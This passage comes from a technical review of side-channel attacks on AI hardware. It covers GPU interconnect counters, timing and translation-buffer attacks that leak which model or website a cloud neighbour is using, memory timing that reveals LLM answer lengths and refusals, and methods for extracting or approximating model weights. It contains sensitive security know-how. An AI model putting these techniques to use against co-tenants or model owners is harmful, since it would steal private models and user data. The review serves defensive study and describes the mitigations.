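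That was enough to tell which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.57%. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. The researchers had recorded all 50 characters beforehand, and drew each one with the same background, camera angle and resolution.

Zhang and colleagues rented one machine with four GPUs from Google and created both virtual machines inside it, so the experiment did not cross a boundary between two Google customers. It shows that the hardware can leak between virtual machines, but not that Google would place two customers on linked GPUs, or leave the link on if it did. NVIDIA's reply to *PAGE404* suggests that operators avoid this.

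The researchers tested only older hardware. The P100 and V100 use the first two versions of NVLink, which connect GPUs directly to one another. They left the third version and NVSwitch, a chip that routes traffic between GPUs, for future work, so their results don't establish whether the "total" counters on current servers include a neighbour's traffic.

### Can a cloud customer reopen the counters?

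Zhang and colleagues argue that NVIDIA's restriction would not stop a spy in a separate virtual machine. Large cloud companies let customers install any version of the GPU driver, so the spy can install one from before the restriction. The attack would work even if the victim had a newer driver, because the spy reads the counters of the spy's own GPU.

Installing a driver from before February 2019 avoids the restriction on performance counters, but only on old hardware. Such a driver can run a P100 or V100, but not an A100 or H100, which NVIDIA introduced later. A spy with administrator rights doesn't need an old driver. The experiments used drivers from series 525 and 535, both released years after the restriction.

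Many cloud customers have administrator rights inside their own virtual machine. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (March 2026) shows customers of the cloud company Crusoe how to use those rights to lift the administrator-only restriction on an H100's counters, by changing a driver setting and restarting. This is reasonable for customers who want to speed up their own programs, and it is fairly safe if the counters cover only a GPU that the customer doesn't share. It becomes a problem if the counters also include traffic from someone else's GPU.

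Some customers share a GPU through containers, which are packages of software that run on the host's operating system instead of having their own. NVIDIA says the host's administrator must either open the counters or start the container with extra rights, so these customers normally can't read the counters on their own. For virtual GPUs, NVIDIA's bulletin refers administrators to the instructions for the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, which the operator also controls.

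The restriction therefore works best where customers share one GPU and the operator keeps administrator rights. It works poorly where each customer controls a whole GPU and the hardware still counts a neighbour's traffic, so the operator would then have to turn off the link or block its counters from outside the virtual machine.

Slowing the counters down does not prevent the leak. When Zhang and colleagues limited the spy to one reading per second, they could still identify Blender's characters with an F1 score above 40%. Blocking the counters completely does not prevent it either if the spy can send data over the same link as the victim, because the spy can time its own transfers and estimate the traffic from the delays. With timing alone, the researchers still identified the characters with an F1 score of 86.9%, compared with 91.6% when they also had the counters.

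## What can a neighbour measure when the counters are closed?

A program that can't read the counters can still time its own work. If a small job normally takes one millisecond and suddenly takes three, another tenant is probably using the same hardware, and the pattern of delays over several seconds may show what that tenant is running. Zhang and colleagues relied on such delays when they didn't use the NVLink counters. An operator can't easily forbid this, because ordinary programs have good reasons to time themselves.

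The idea of timing a program instead of reading the GPU's counters goes back at least to 2019, when Liu, Wei and colleagues proposed it for virtual GPUs in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*. Virtual machines usually can't access the counters, so their spy repeatedly ran a tiny program and recorded how long each run took. The program used both memory and arithmetic units, and it slowed down whenever the victim's virtual machine used them too. The researchers describe its running time as a low-resolution performance counter.

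Given sequences of 1,000 timings, the best classifiers identified which of five image-recognition models the victim was using for inference, with no mistakes in the test. But this was an easy case, because the GPU was the small one inside an Intel desktop processor, where a neural network slowed the spy noticeably, and the machine ran only two virtual machines.

*TEXAS* (Motta, 2026) tested 30 models on three consumer GPUs, including NVIDIA's recent RTX 5070. The spy timed two parts of the GPU in turn and combined the results. A classifier recognised the general type of program, such as a transformer (the design behind most language models), an image generator or a cryptocurrency miner, with an F1 score above 0.90. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.63 for those with similar structures to 0.96 for distinctive ones. Motta had to retrain the classifier for each GPU.

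### Timing the neighbour's turns

These spies relied on the victim slowing them down by competing for memory or arithmetic units. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) showed in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that when programs take turns on a GPU, a spy can do without this competition by measuring only how long each of the victim's turns lasts.

NVIDIA has not fully explained how its GPUs divide time between programs. Kim and colleagues found by experiment that, on three generations of GPU, each program's turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. A turn ends early if the program runs out of work, so its length depends on what the program is doing.

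The spy runs an empty loop that needs slightly more than one turn on the GPU. The loop starts in one of the spy's turns, stops while the victim has the GPU, and finishes in the spy's next turn. The spy knows how long the loop takes alone, so any extra time must come from the wait. If the loop takes 1.4 milliseconds longer than it does alone, and switching between programs accounts for 0.2 of that, the victim's turn lasted about 1.2 milliseconds. By repeating this thousands of times, the spy gets a record of the victim's turns.

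Kim and colleagues used these records to identify 20 image-recognition models from three families. They recorded 100 rounds of training for each model, trained a classifier on the recordings, and tested it on new rounds. The average F1 score across three GPUs was 94.40%, whereas a random guess among 20 models would be right 5% of the time. The score was 94.80% when the victim and the spy used the same pictures and 94.00% when the victim trained on pictures the spy had never used, so the pattern comes mainly from the model.

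Other programs on the GPU made the attack much less accurate. The researchers ran one, two or three copies of an unrelated program alongside the victim, both when they made the reference recordings and when they attacked. The average F1 score over all nine combinations was 73.74%. It was 85.87% when the number of copies was the same in both stages, but fell to 50.16% when the spy had made the reference recordings with one copy running and attacked with three. Kim and colleagues point out that a spy can often see how many programs are running and choose reference recordings made with the same number.

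In this study, as in Leaky DNN, all the AI victims were models being trained. Training gives a spy more to record than inference does, so the results don't show how well the attack would identify a model that is serving customers. Fu and colleagues have since used the same kind of probe during inference to learn an agent's approval setting.

An operator could use MPS to run programs at the same time instead of in turns. This would hide one AI program's turns from another, but it would also bring back the competition for hardware that other spies measure. Graphics programs still take turns under MPS, so their turns remain visible. With MPS on, Kim and colleagues could tell with 93.56% accuracy which of 200 websites a browser was displaying.

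They suggest giving every program turns of equal length, but did not test this. They also expect MIG to stop the attack when the spy and victim have separate instances. But Gu, Levine and colleagues (*Behind Bars*, 2026) and Nazaraliyev and colleagues found other timing leaks between instances.

### Traces in the translation buffer

Time-sliced virtual GPUs also make programs take turns, so a spy in one virtual machine can't compete with a victim in another for the GPU's memory or arithmetic units. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) therefore looked for traces that the victim leaves in the GPU's translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recent address translations. They used Prime+Probe, in which the spy fills the buffer just before the victim's turn and checks afterwards which entries are gone.

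The attack uses the translation buffer instead of the data cache because a program's turn lasts milliseconds, long enough to replace everything in the cache. Each buffer entry covers a large stretch of memory, so the victim displaces fewer entries.

The spy had to fill the buffer before the victim's turn and check it afterwards, so the spy program had to detect each switch. A graphics program could also use most parts of the buffer in a single turn, so knowing that the victim had used a part revealed little. Jin and colleagues solved this second problem by measuring how heavily the victim had used each part, on a scale from 0 to 8.

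Memory was another obstacle. A program on a virtual GPU normally receives memory in 2-megabyte pages. With pages that size, a spy would need 64 gigabytes to fill any chosen part of the buffer, but a customer typically gets between 4 and 12. The researchers found a way to obtain smaller pages, which reduced the memory needed to an amount a customer could get.

In one experiment, the victim played the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 on a virtual machine. On each of four maps, the spy correctly identified which of six places the victim's character was hiding in. In the other experiment, the spy identified which of 100 websites the victim was visiting with 91% accuracy, after making reference recordings in a different virtual machine. A neural network's use of memory also depends on its design, so the same method might recognise a network. The experiments do not establish how well, because neither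 attacked an AI model.

The researchers ran both attacks on their own server, using an NVIDIA A10, a GPU that several cloud companies rent out in shares. They argue that other customers would create fairly little noise in a real cloud because GPU time is expensive, so operators put few customers on each GPU and customers leave as soon as they finish. Measurements on Microsoft Azure and Vultr also indicated that both used the same scheduling policy as the test server.

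NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug, but told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would isolate the buffer better. On existing GPUs, NVIDIA could empty the buffer after every turn. Programs would then have to rebuild their translations each time, which the researchers think may be too slow for commercial use. Making all turns the same length would probably not help, because the spy examines what the victim displaced, not how long the turn lasted.

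### A signal between separate GPUs

A customer who rents a whole GPU doesn't share its translation buffer or take turns on the GPU with other customers, but still shares the server's main memory with them. Song and colleagues spied on one GPU from another by timing reads of the spy's own buffer in main memory. How much these reads slow down depends more on the number of different memory pages the victim uses than on the amount of data it sends.

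Song and colleagues ran a test program on the victim's GPU that wrote 4 gigabytes per second to main memory. The spy's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the program spread these writes over a large region, but no longer than usual when it wrote repeatedly to the same small region. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 megabytes and then levelled off. Writing faster increased the delay for larger regions, but no speed they tried produced a measurable signal for the smallest ones.

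The likely reason is that the victim's page-table lookups compete with the spy's reads. These lookups become frequent once the victim uses more pages than its GPU's translation unit can store entries for.

To check this, the researchers turned translation off on their workstation and then on again. With translation on, the victim's writes delayed the spy by 70 to 79 nanoseconds. The delay disappeared with translation off and returned, at 70 nanoseconds, when translation was restored. Each GPU had its own translation unit, so the two programs could not have been competing for space in a single translation buffer.

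This is good evidence that the signal depends on translation, but it isn't conclusive about the role of the lookups. Turning translation off can change other parts of the data's route, and the researchers had no direct count of lookups. They couldn't repeat the test on their other two machines because they didn't administer them. Operators can't turn translation off as a defence, because translation also restricts which parts of main memory each GPU can reach.

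Only writes from the GPU to main memory produced this page-dependent signal. This explains why a real language model was much harder to detect than the test program. The model read about 8 gigabytes per second from main memory, mostly weights, but wrote only about 1 gigabyte per second back.

### Answer lengths and refusals

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so memory traffic lasts longer when the answer is longer. After calibrating on an earlier run of the same model, the spy can work out the answer's length from how long the slow reads last.

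Song and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 between the measured durations and the true answer lengths. A rank correlation is 1 if sorting the answers by duration gives the same order as sorting them by length, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across five models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights), the correlation ranged from 0.95 to 0.998.

In those tests the researchers set the length of each answer. When they let the model end its answers on its own, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. On most models, the timings were no better than a coarse measure of utilisation at the simpler task of sorting answers into short, medium and long.

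The correlations also leave out the runs in which the spy couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began. The researchers restarted the three larger models nine times in all, and the attack worked in six of those runs. In the other three, the normal read time drifted, and the spy merged several answers or split one. The spy also merged answers that were less than about a second apart. When the model handled two requests at once, the spy found only two periods of activity in a series of 60 requests.

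The spy also needed main memory to be busy. On an otherwise idle server, the spy had to create extra traffic, which an operator could notice. The timing program itself did not measurably slow the victim.

The same durations can reveal whether a model refused a request, provided its refusals are much shorter than its answers. Balanced accuracy was highest for the smallest model, at 0.955 on 44 prompts.

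| Model | Runs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | Balanced accuracy of 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3 | Balanced accuracy of 0.65 and 0.82; one run failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | One run at chance level; two failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3 | No usable difference in length |

The attack failed on Mistral only because the model answered nearly all the forbidden requests at full length. Where the attack works, the attacker learns that a neighbour made a request the model treats as against its rules, but not what the request was.

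### Which servers leak, and what stops it

Song and colleagues also tested vLLM, widely used software for serving language models, with an add-on called LMCache. LMCache moved the model's key-value cache to main memory. This cache stores results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text.

This production set-up didn't leak in any of four configurations. Given one reading from a busy moment and one from an idle moment, the spy would have picked the busy one 49.5% to 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Even a continuous batch of 48 requests, with peaks of 8.47 gigabytes per second, produced no detectable leak.

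This is probably because vLLM wrote to main memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and was otherwise quiet, so its average traffic was low. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the researchers found no signal below an average of about 2 gigabytes per second. This figure comes from a single run and is not a safe limit for every machine, since on the workstation they detected a real model that sent less than 1 gigabyte per second.

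Other serving software can leak if it writes steadily. SGLang, with part of the model's weights in main memory, sent about 6 gigabytes per second almost without pause, and the durations the spy measured had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the lengths of SGLang's answers. But the spy could not detect a model with 7 billion parameters that ran mostly from main memory, because it took about 1.3 seconds per token and so produced little traffic per second.

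One of the two defences Song and colleagues tested is to put customers who don't trust each other on different memory controllers, which almost eliminates the delay. It requires a server with more than one controller and an operator who can assign customers to them.

In the other defence, the victim uses a constant number of pages, so that light and heavy use look the same. Without it, a spy could distinguish a small region from a large one with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When the victim always used at least 64 megabytes, the accuracy fell to 0.70, and at 256 megabytes it fell to 0.47, which is chance level. It fell even though the spy had retrained on recordings of the defended program. The researchers did not test whether the defence also hides the length of an answer, or measure how much it would slow a real service.

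### What the spy needs beforehand

None of these attacks requires administrator rights, access to counters or any help from the victim. Like the attacks that use counters, though, they require the spy to practise beforehand. This is easy if the victim uses a public model, since the spy can download it and run it on similar hardware. To watch a company's private model, the spy would have to find a substitute that behaves in much the same way.

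The spy also needs a machine with little other activity. Song and colleagues checked that no unrelated GPU jobs were running during their tests, and Fu and colleagues assumed that no third customer shared the victim's GPU instance. Jin and colleagues may be right that few customers share a GPU, but a single customer who serves many people at once can also make the spy's measurements harder to interpret. A small company that runs a public model for one user at a time is therefore a much easier target than a busy service whose requests overlap.

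## Can side channels recover a model's weights?

Researchers have used side channels to recover weights from small neural networks and to build working substitutes for larger ones. The best results came when the attacker controlled the victim's machine or could hold a probe near its chip. An ordinary co-tenant learns much less, and no one has used these side channels to copy the weights of a large language model.

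People use "stealing a model" for four different goals. The easiest is to identify the model from a list of known ones. The second is to recover the architecture, meaning the type and dimensions of every layer, even if the design is unpublished. Yan and colleagues tried to do this through a shared cache. The third is to build a functional equivalent, which gives the same outputs as the victim model on the inputs the attacker cares about, even if its weights differ. The fourth is to make an exact copy, which has the same weights as the victim.

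Identifying a model matters much more if it is built on public weights. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, training it further on the hospital's own records. An attacker who recognises Llama 3.1 can download the original weights, so only the changes from fine-tuning remain secret. Many companies fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken* that an attacker then needs to extract only the smaller set.

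### How long would the weights take to send?

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.12 trillion bits. The faster of the two NVLink covert channels that Zhang and colleagues built carries 70.59 kilobits per second, so it would need about 184 days to send them. Song and colleagues' channel through main memory carries 20 bits per second and would need about 1,770 years. Sending a LoRA fine-tune with 100 million 16-bit weights would take a little over six hours over the NVLink channel and about two and a half years through main memory.

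Reaching these rates requires a cooperating sender that already holds the weights, so they don't measure how fast a victim that isn't cooperating leaks. The same is true of the 45.5 kilobits per second that *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) reports for NVLink. A model answering questions usually produces the same memory traffic whatever the values of its weights.

To learn a weight, an attacker needs a measurable signal that depends on the weight's value. Researchers have found such signals in software that takes shortcuts for some numbers, in encrypted memory, in a processor's matrix unit and in chips' power draw.

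### Solving for weights inside an enclave

Intel's SGX is a trusted execution environment that protects part of a program, called an enclave, from the machine's operating system. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious host and recovered weights from networks inside an enclave.

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Many activation functions calculate an exponential, and the standard code for this takes shortcuts. For instance, if the sum is above about 88.72, the result is too large for the number format and the code stops early.

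An attacker who controls the host can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which page of memory it has just used. This is enough to count the instructions in the exponential code and tell whether it stopped early. The attacker can't see the sum, but they choose the network's inputs, so they can adjust one input until a tiny change makes the code switch from one case to the other, at which point they know the sum.

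A neuron with one input has two unknowns, its weight w and its bias b. The code stops early when the neuron's sum, w times the input plus b, rises to 88.72 or falls to about −103.97. If the neuron reaches these thresholds at inputs of 44.11 and −52.235, then 44.11w + b = 88.72 and −52.235w + b = −103.97. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 96.345w = 192.69, so the weight is 2 and the bias is 0.5. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns and needs 12 such equations.

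The main victim was a network that predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 parameters of its 100-neuron first layer (1,100 weights and 100 biases). After 20 search steps per parameter, the average error was 0.008, but the largest was 4.5. After 55 steps, the average was 0.0004 and the largest was 0.15. Even 20 steps per parameter requires 24,000 queries for this one small layer, plus some to find good starting points.

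The network was also an easy target because its first layer used the plain exponential as its activation function and the enclave accepted inputs of any size. The researchers say that scaling inputs to a fixed range might block the fast search.

Deeper layers are harder to attack because the attacker can control their inputs only through the layers before them. The researchers tried to attack a deeper layer in a second network, which had two inputs and hidden layers of four and eight neurons. Its activation function, the sigmoid, turns every sum into a number between 0 and 1, which is usually too small for the next layer to reach the large thresholds. They recovered the first layer but only partial information about the second, because they could not determine the signs needed to solve for its weights.

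The weakness also exists outside the enclaves built for the experiment. The researchers checked several widely used AI libraries and found that PyTorch's sigmoid function on CPUs behaved differently for different inputs. TensorFlow's CPU version showed no such differences in the four functions they checked. The researchers attribute this kind of safety to luck, since programmers had written the code for speed and had not tried to hide anything.

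### Generating weights from encrypted memory

Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft* (2024), also assumed a malicious host, but sought functionally equivalent weights instead of the exact ones. They exploited a weakness in how some trusted execution environments, including AMD's SEV, encrypt memory. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The host can't decrypt it, but if it doesn't change after a write, the program must have written the same value again.

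Long decimal numbers rarely repeat by chance, but neural networks produce many repeats because a common activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If a network calculates the sums −1.2, −0.4, 0.7 and −0.3, ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 0.7 and 0. When the network writes these results to one address in turn, the host sees that the second write leaves the value unchanged and that the third and fourth change it. The pattern depends on which sums are negative, and therefore on the weights, but it contains far too little information to calculate each weight.

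Yuan and colleagues instead trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another network. To attack a model that recognises digits, for example, they made 28 tasks from eight digits that the victim didn't handle. Each task was to tell two of those digits apart. They trained networks for these tasks and recorded their ciphertext patterns, and the hypernetwork learned to turn a pattern into weights that solved the task. The attack then needed the pattern from only one run of a two-class victim, or from at least one run per class for a victim with more classes.

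The table shows results for victims with the ResNet design.

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits (MNIST) | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Two classes of chest X-ray | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Two kinds of object (CIFAR10) | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Ten kinds of object (ImageNet), one substitute | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| Ten kinds of object (ImageNet), vote among 21 substitutes | 90–95% | 91–94% |

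These results are all well above chance, so the substitutes work. The victims ranged from LeNet, a very small network, to ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. The substitutes for the ResNets had just five layers, so their weights don't correspond to the victims'. The ImageNet tasks used only two or ten of the usual 1,000 classes.

The researchers also attacked a vision transformer, a design related to language models. They generated only its attention layers because they assumed an owner would protect just those and leave the rest of the model public.

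Yuan and colleagues simulated most of the recordings because the tool they needed for precise recording on AMD's hardware did not work with the latest firmware. They imitated it with a program that traces memory writes, which matched the real tool on the programs where they could compare the two. The results are good evidence that ciphertext patterns contain useful information about a network, but weaker evidence that an attacker could easily collect those patterns from a live service.

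The researchers also argue that a substitute picks up some of the victim's particular behaviour, because the two sometimes make the same mistakes. With LeNet on handwritten digits, victim and substitute agreed on 87% to 91% of images. A victim that is right 96% of the time and a substitute that is right 88% of the time would agree on about 85% if their mistakes were unrelated. But both are likely to fail on badly written digits, so the extra agreement is weak evidence for the claim.

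The test on training data is more convincing. It used the substitute models to guess whether an image had been in the victim's training data. These guesses were right 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 67% to 81% for the same method with the victim's real weights.

### Which weights are zero?

An attacker with only an ordinary user's rights can learn something about weights too. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit in Intel's recent server processors, runs faster when the matrices contain more zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 processor cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zero and 38,747 when all were.

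The attacker runs a program on the same server as the victim's model, sends inputs to the model and times the replies. A non-zero input value makes the calculation slightly slower if the matching weight is also non-zero, but makes no difference if the weight is zero. The attacker sends many random inputs and scores each position by how often a non-zero value there coincides with a slow reply.

After 50 minutes, Dizani and colleagues had correctly identified which of the weights for 64 input elements were zero. After five minutes, the success rate was 60%. The attack needs no shared cache and doesn't use the model's answers, so hiding or rounding those answers doesn't stop the attack. Intel confirmed the findings.

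The attack targeted a single-layer network and revealed one bit per weight, at 76.8 bits per hour. A language model with 70 billion parameters may contain matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, and the attack would take about 100 years to cover one of them at that rate. Learning which weights are zero would also reveal little about most such models, since few of their weights are exactly zero unless the model has been pruned to reduce computation.

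Busy services should also be harder to attack, because the timing difference was clearly measurable only when the matrix unit had been idle for a while. Keeping the unit active all the time would hide the difference but use 2.59% to 12.33% more power.

### Measuring the chip itself

Attackers with physical access to the hardware have recovered a larger number of exact weights. The power a chip draws depends partly on how many bits change when it replaces one number with another. A chip usually calculates a neuron's sum in steps, adding one weighted input at a time. An attacker who knows the inputs can try every possible value for the first weight, predict how many bits would change on each run, and compare those predictions with the power measured over many runs. The value whose predictions match best is probably right, and the attacker can then move on to the next weight.

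In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues introduced this approach for neural networks. They measured the power use and electromagnetic emissions of two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household appliances, and estimated weights to a precision of 0.01. They could also count the layers and neurons and identify the activation functions. They tested small, fully connected networks on chips that perform one operation at a time.

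GPUs are harder to measure because thousands of threads run together and add noise. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes an attack on two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers of the kind used in cameras and drones. The researchers removed the cooling from each board and held an electromagnetic probe near its power circuits. They already knew the model's architecture, an image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B0.

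| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to calculate one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters. At six minutes per parameter, one computer would need about 60 years to calculate them all, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. In deeper layers of the 8-bit version, the chip adds four weighted inputs in one step, so an attacker has to guess four weights together from more than four billion combinations. Horvath and colleagues could not afford to extract the full model, but thought a well-funded company or government could.

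The researchers expect the method to also work on data-centre GPUs, with more probes and at greater cost, but did not test this. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

### Why deeper networks resist

The BarraCUDA experiments used random rather than trained weights and recovered only the first layers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method would work on all the layers of trained networks, simulating an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements.

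Under these conditions, an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to recover a key from AES, a standard encryption method. Building a copy as accurate as the victim took 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for VGG-11, which has 11 layers. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the researchers' count, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With a realistic amount of noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million recordings.

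One reason is that a network gradually discards information. A model that labels photographs reduces millions of different pictures to a few labels, so the numbers in its later layers vary less, and the attack needs that variation to tell one possible weight from another. Using realistic pictures as inputs, instead of random noise, helps somewhat.

Rounding can also hide differences between weights. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If a running sum is 8 and the next input is 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.002 both leave the sum at 8 after rounding. The chip then behaves identically for both, so even perfect measurements of that step can't distinguish them.

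The same rounding makes an approximate copy easier to build, because an error too small to change the sum doesn't change the answer either. Qaiss and colleagues found that a working copy needed far fewer recordings than an exact one. They consider recovering a full set of exact weights under realistic conditions an unsolved problem.

Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Kraken* extracted weights from a two-layer image network that used tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that handle most of the arithmetic in large models. It also took measurements through glass, 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090 running a language model, and found signals related to the model's weights, but it describes this part as exploratory. According to Qaiss and colleagues, physical attacks so far have either recovered a small number of weights from early layers or assumed that the attacker already knew the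 preceding weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses electromagnetic measurements to recover a language model's output and its users' prompts, not its weights.

### Can partial leaks help an attacker who asks questions?

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reviewed the field in 2026 for the blog Computer Architecture Today. He thinks no existing side channel can reliably recover the parameters of models with billions of weights, and that an exact copy is practically impossible at that scale. The results above support this.

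But Rakin argues that attackers don't need an exact copy. They can train a substitute on the victim model's outputs, and side channels can make this easier. It would help to know how many weights are zero, whether each weight is positive or negative, and which number format the model uses. A 4-bit weight, for instance, can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 bit patterns for a 16-bit weight.

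Yuan and colleagues tested this combination on small networks. They initialized a substitute model with the weights generated by HyperTheft, then trained it further on the victim's answers. The substitute matched the victim's accuracy after a number of queries equal to about 15% of the victim's training examples, compared with at least 80% when starting from scratch.

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) used a side channel to split a network on a microcontroller into simpler parts, and queries to work out the weights of each part. The queries needed to return only the network's final answers, not confidence scores. Their copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters gave the same answer as the original 93.2% of the time. For a shortened version of MobileNet, an image network for phones, the figure was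 88.4%.

Scaling this up to language models would be difficult, partly because hints about individual weights also add up to a lot of data. The signs alone of 70 billion weights take 70 billion bits, which would need more than 11 days to send even over the fast NVLink covert channel. Facts about the whole model, such as its number format or its overall share of zeros, are more realistic targets because they take far fewer bits, but they narrow the search less. Rakin also notes that training a substitute usually requires some of the victim's training data, which a co-tenant may be unable to get.

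### When attackers read the weights directly

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) similarly states that timing attacks based on congestion in shared connections reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. The paper mentions this briefly and doesn't test it, since these attacks are outside its scope, but the claim fits the published results on large models. THOR is a partial exception because it uses timing to learn about individual weights, though only in a tiny network and through the processor's arithmetic.

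Jain and colleagues worry more about attackers who read the weights themselves, by tapping the PCIe connection or copying the GPU's memory. These attacks capture the data itself rather than a by-product of using it, so they are not side channels. They are also much faster. The researchers estimate that copying a 48-gigabyte model over PCIe takes about 45 seconds. At that rate, the 70-billion-weight model would take a little over two minutes, compared with 184 days over the NVLink covert channel.

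An attacker still has to put the copied memory back in order, but AI software usually stores weights in long, unbroken blocks, which makes this easier. Jain and colleagues reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. They knew its architecture and had one correct input-output pair to check their work against.

A co-tenant can sometimes get this kind of access too. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to read another program's data on the same GPU. The researchers copied weights from several language models and calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and the share of zeros. Fine-tuning barely changed these statistics. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1 with the original, which was enough to identify the public model they were based on.

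## Can side channels recover sensor data and other inputs?

Side channels can reveal a model's inputs, but attackers usually recover much less than the original data. Suppose a hospital runs a chest X-ray through a model on a shared machine. An attacker might infer a fact about the X-ray, such as which disease it shows. An attacker with better measurements might reconstruct an image that resembles the X-ray but may contain invented details. The attacker would have to read the X-ray from memory to get an exact copy.

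The values of a model's inputs, like those of its weights, usually have little effect on timing or cache use. Inputs leak when the software's running time or memory accesses depend on them, for example because it does more computation when a prediction is uncertain or looks up a different table entry for each word.

### Following a vehicle through its cache use

*Stealthy Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles with Cache Side Channels* (Luo, Myers and Suh, 2020) showed that the software a self-driving vehicle uses to locate itself on a map can reveal the vehicle's route to another program on the same computer. That program could be a music app with no permission to read the vehicle's sensors or position.

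The attacked software uses adaptive Monte Carlo localisation (AMCL), which places many guesses about the vehicle's position, known as particles, on the map. For each particle, it uses the laser scanner's latest distance measurements to calculate where the surrounding obstacles would be if the vehicle were there, then compares the result with the map. The particles that match best cluster around the vehicle's likely position.

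More particles give a more reliable estimate but require more computation, so AMCL adjusts their number. It divides the map into squares and counts the number, k, that contain particles. For a permitted error of ε, it needs roughly (k − 1) ÷ (2ε) particles, multiplied by a correction for the required level of confidence. If ε is 0.05, the formula gives 90 particles before the correction when k is 10, and 2,990 when k is 300. AMCL therefore uses more particles when it is less certain, and accesses more memory because it stores each particle in a different place.

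Luo and colleagues noticed that the number of particles rose when the vehicle turned. AMCL nearly always used either its minimum or its maximum number of particles (500 and 16,000 in one test), so a spy only has to distinguish "few" from "many". Their spy measured the cache with Prime+Probe three to ten times a second. One classifier turned the measurements into a sequence of "few" and "many", and another matched that sequence against a list of known routes.

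| Test | Random guess | Spy on the same core, using its private cache | Spy using the last-level cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, seven routes through a maze | 14.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| Recorded car journeys, seven stretches of road in Oxford | 14.3% | 74.6% | 73.0% |

The last column is more realistic, because the spy doesn't have to run on the same core as the victim.

The Oxford recordings came from a Nissan LEAF that drove the same 10-kilometre route many times in 2014 and 2015. Luo and colleagues divided the route into seven segments and replayed 126 recordings on a laboratory computer. The spy therefore only had to recognise a segment of one familiar route, which is much easier than finding a car's route through a whole city. The recordings also varied in length, which may have made them easier to classify.

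Better cache measurements would have improved the Oxford result only slightly. Even with the true particle numbers, the route classifier identified only 79.4% of the segments. Particle numbers carry limited information about a route. They rise for both left and right turns, so a route can look like its mirror image, and they stay low on a long motorway.

A spy who knows where the vehicle started can also estimate where it is now. In a simulated maze of 16 by 16 squares, estimates from the last-level cache were off by 3.17 squares on average, compared with 6.01 for random guesses.

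The attacker needs to know the vehicle's hardware and software and to have a map and sensor recordings of the area, perhaps from driving another vehicle there. Some positioning software, such as a Kalman filter, would not leak this way because it accesses largely the same data whatever the sensor readings are. But Luo and colleagues expected adaptive software to become more common, and suggested that similar attacks might work on object detectors, whose workload can depend on what is in the camera image. They recommended running driving software on separate hardware, but the car-parts supplier Visteon already had a product that ran driver assistance and entertainment on one processor.

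### Rebuilding pictures from encrypted memory

In *CIPHERSTEAL* (2025), Yuan, Liu and colleagues tried to recover whole input pictures from neural networks running inside a trusted execution environment. As in HyperTheft, the attacker is a malicious host that can see whether encrypted memory changes after each write, which an ordinary co-tenant can't see.

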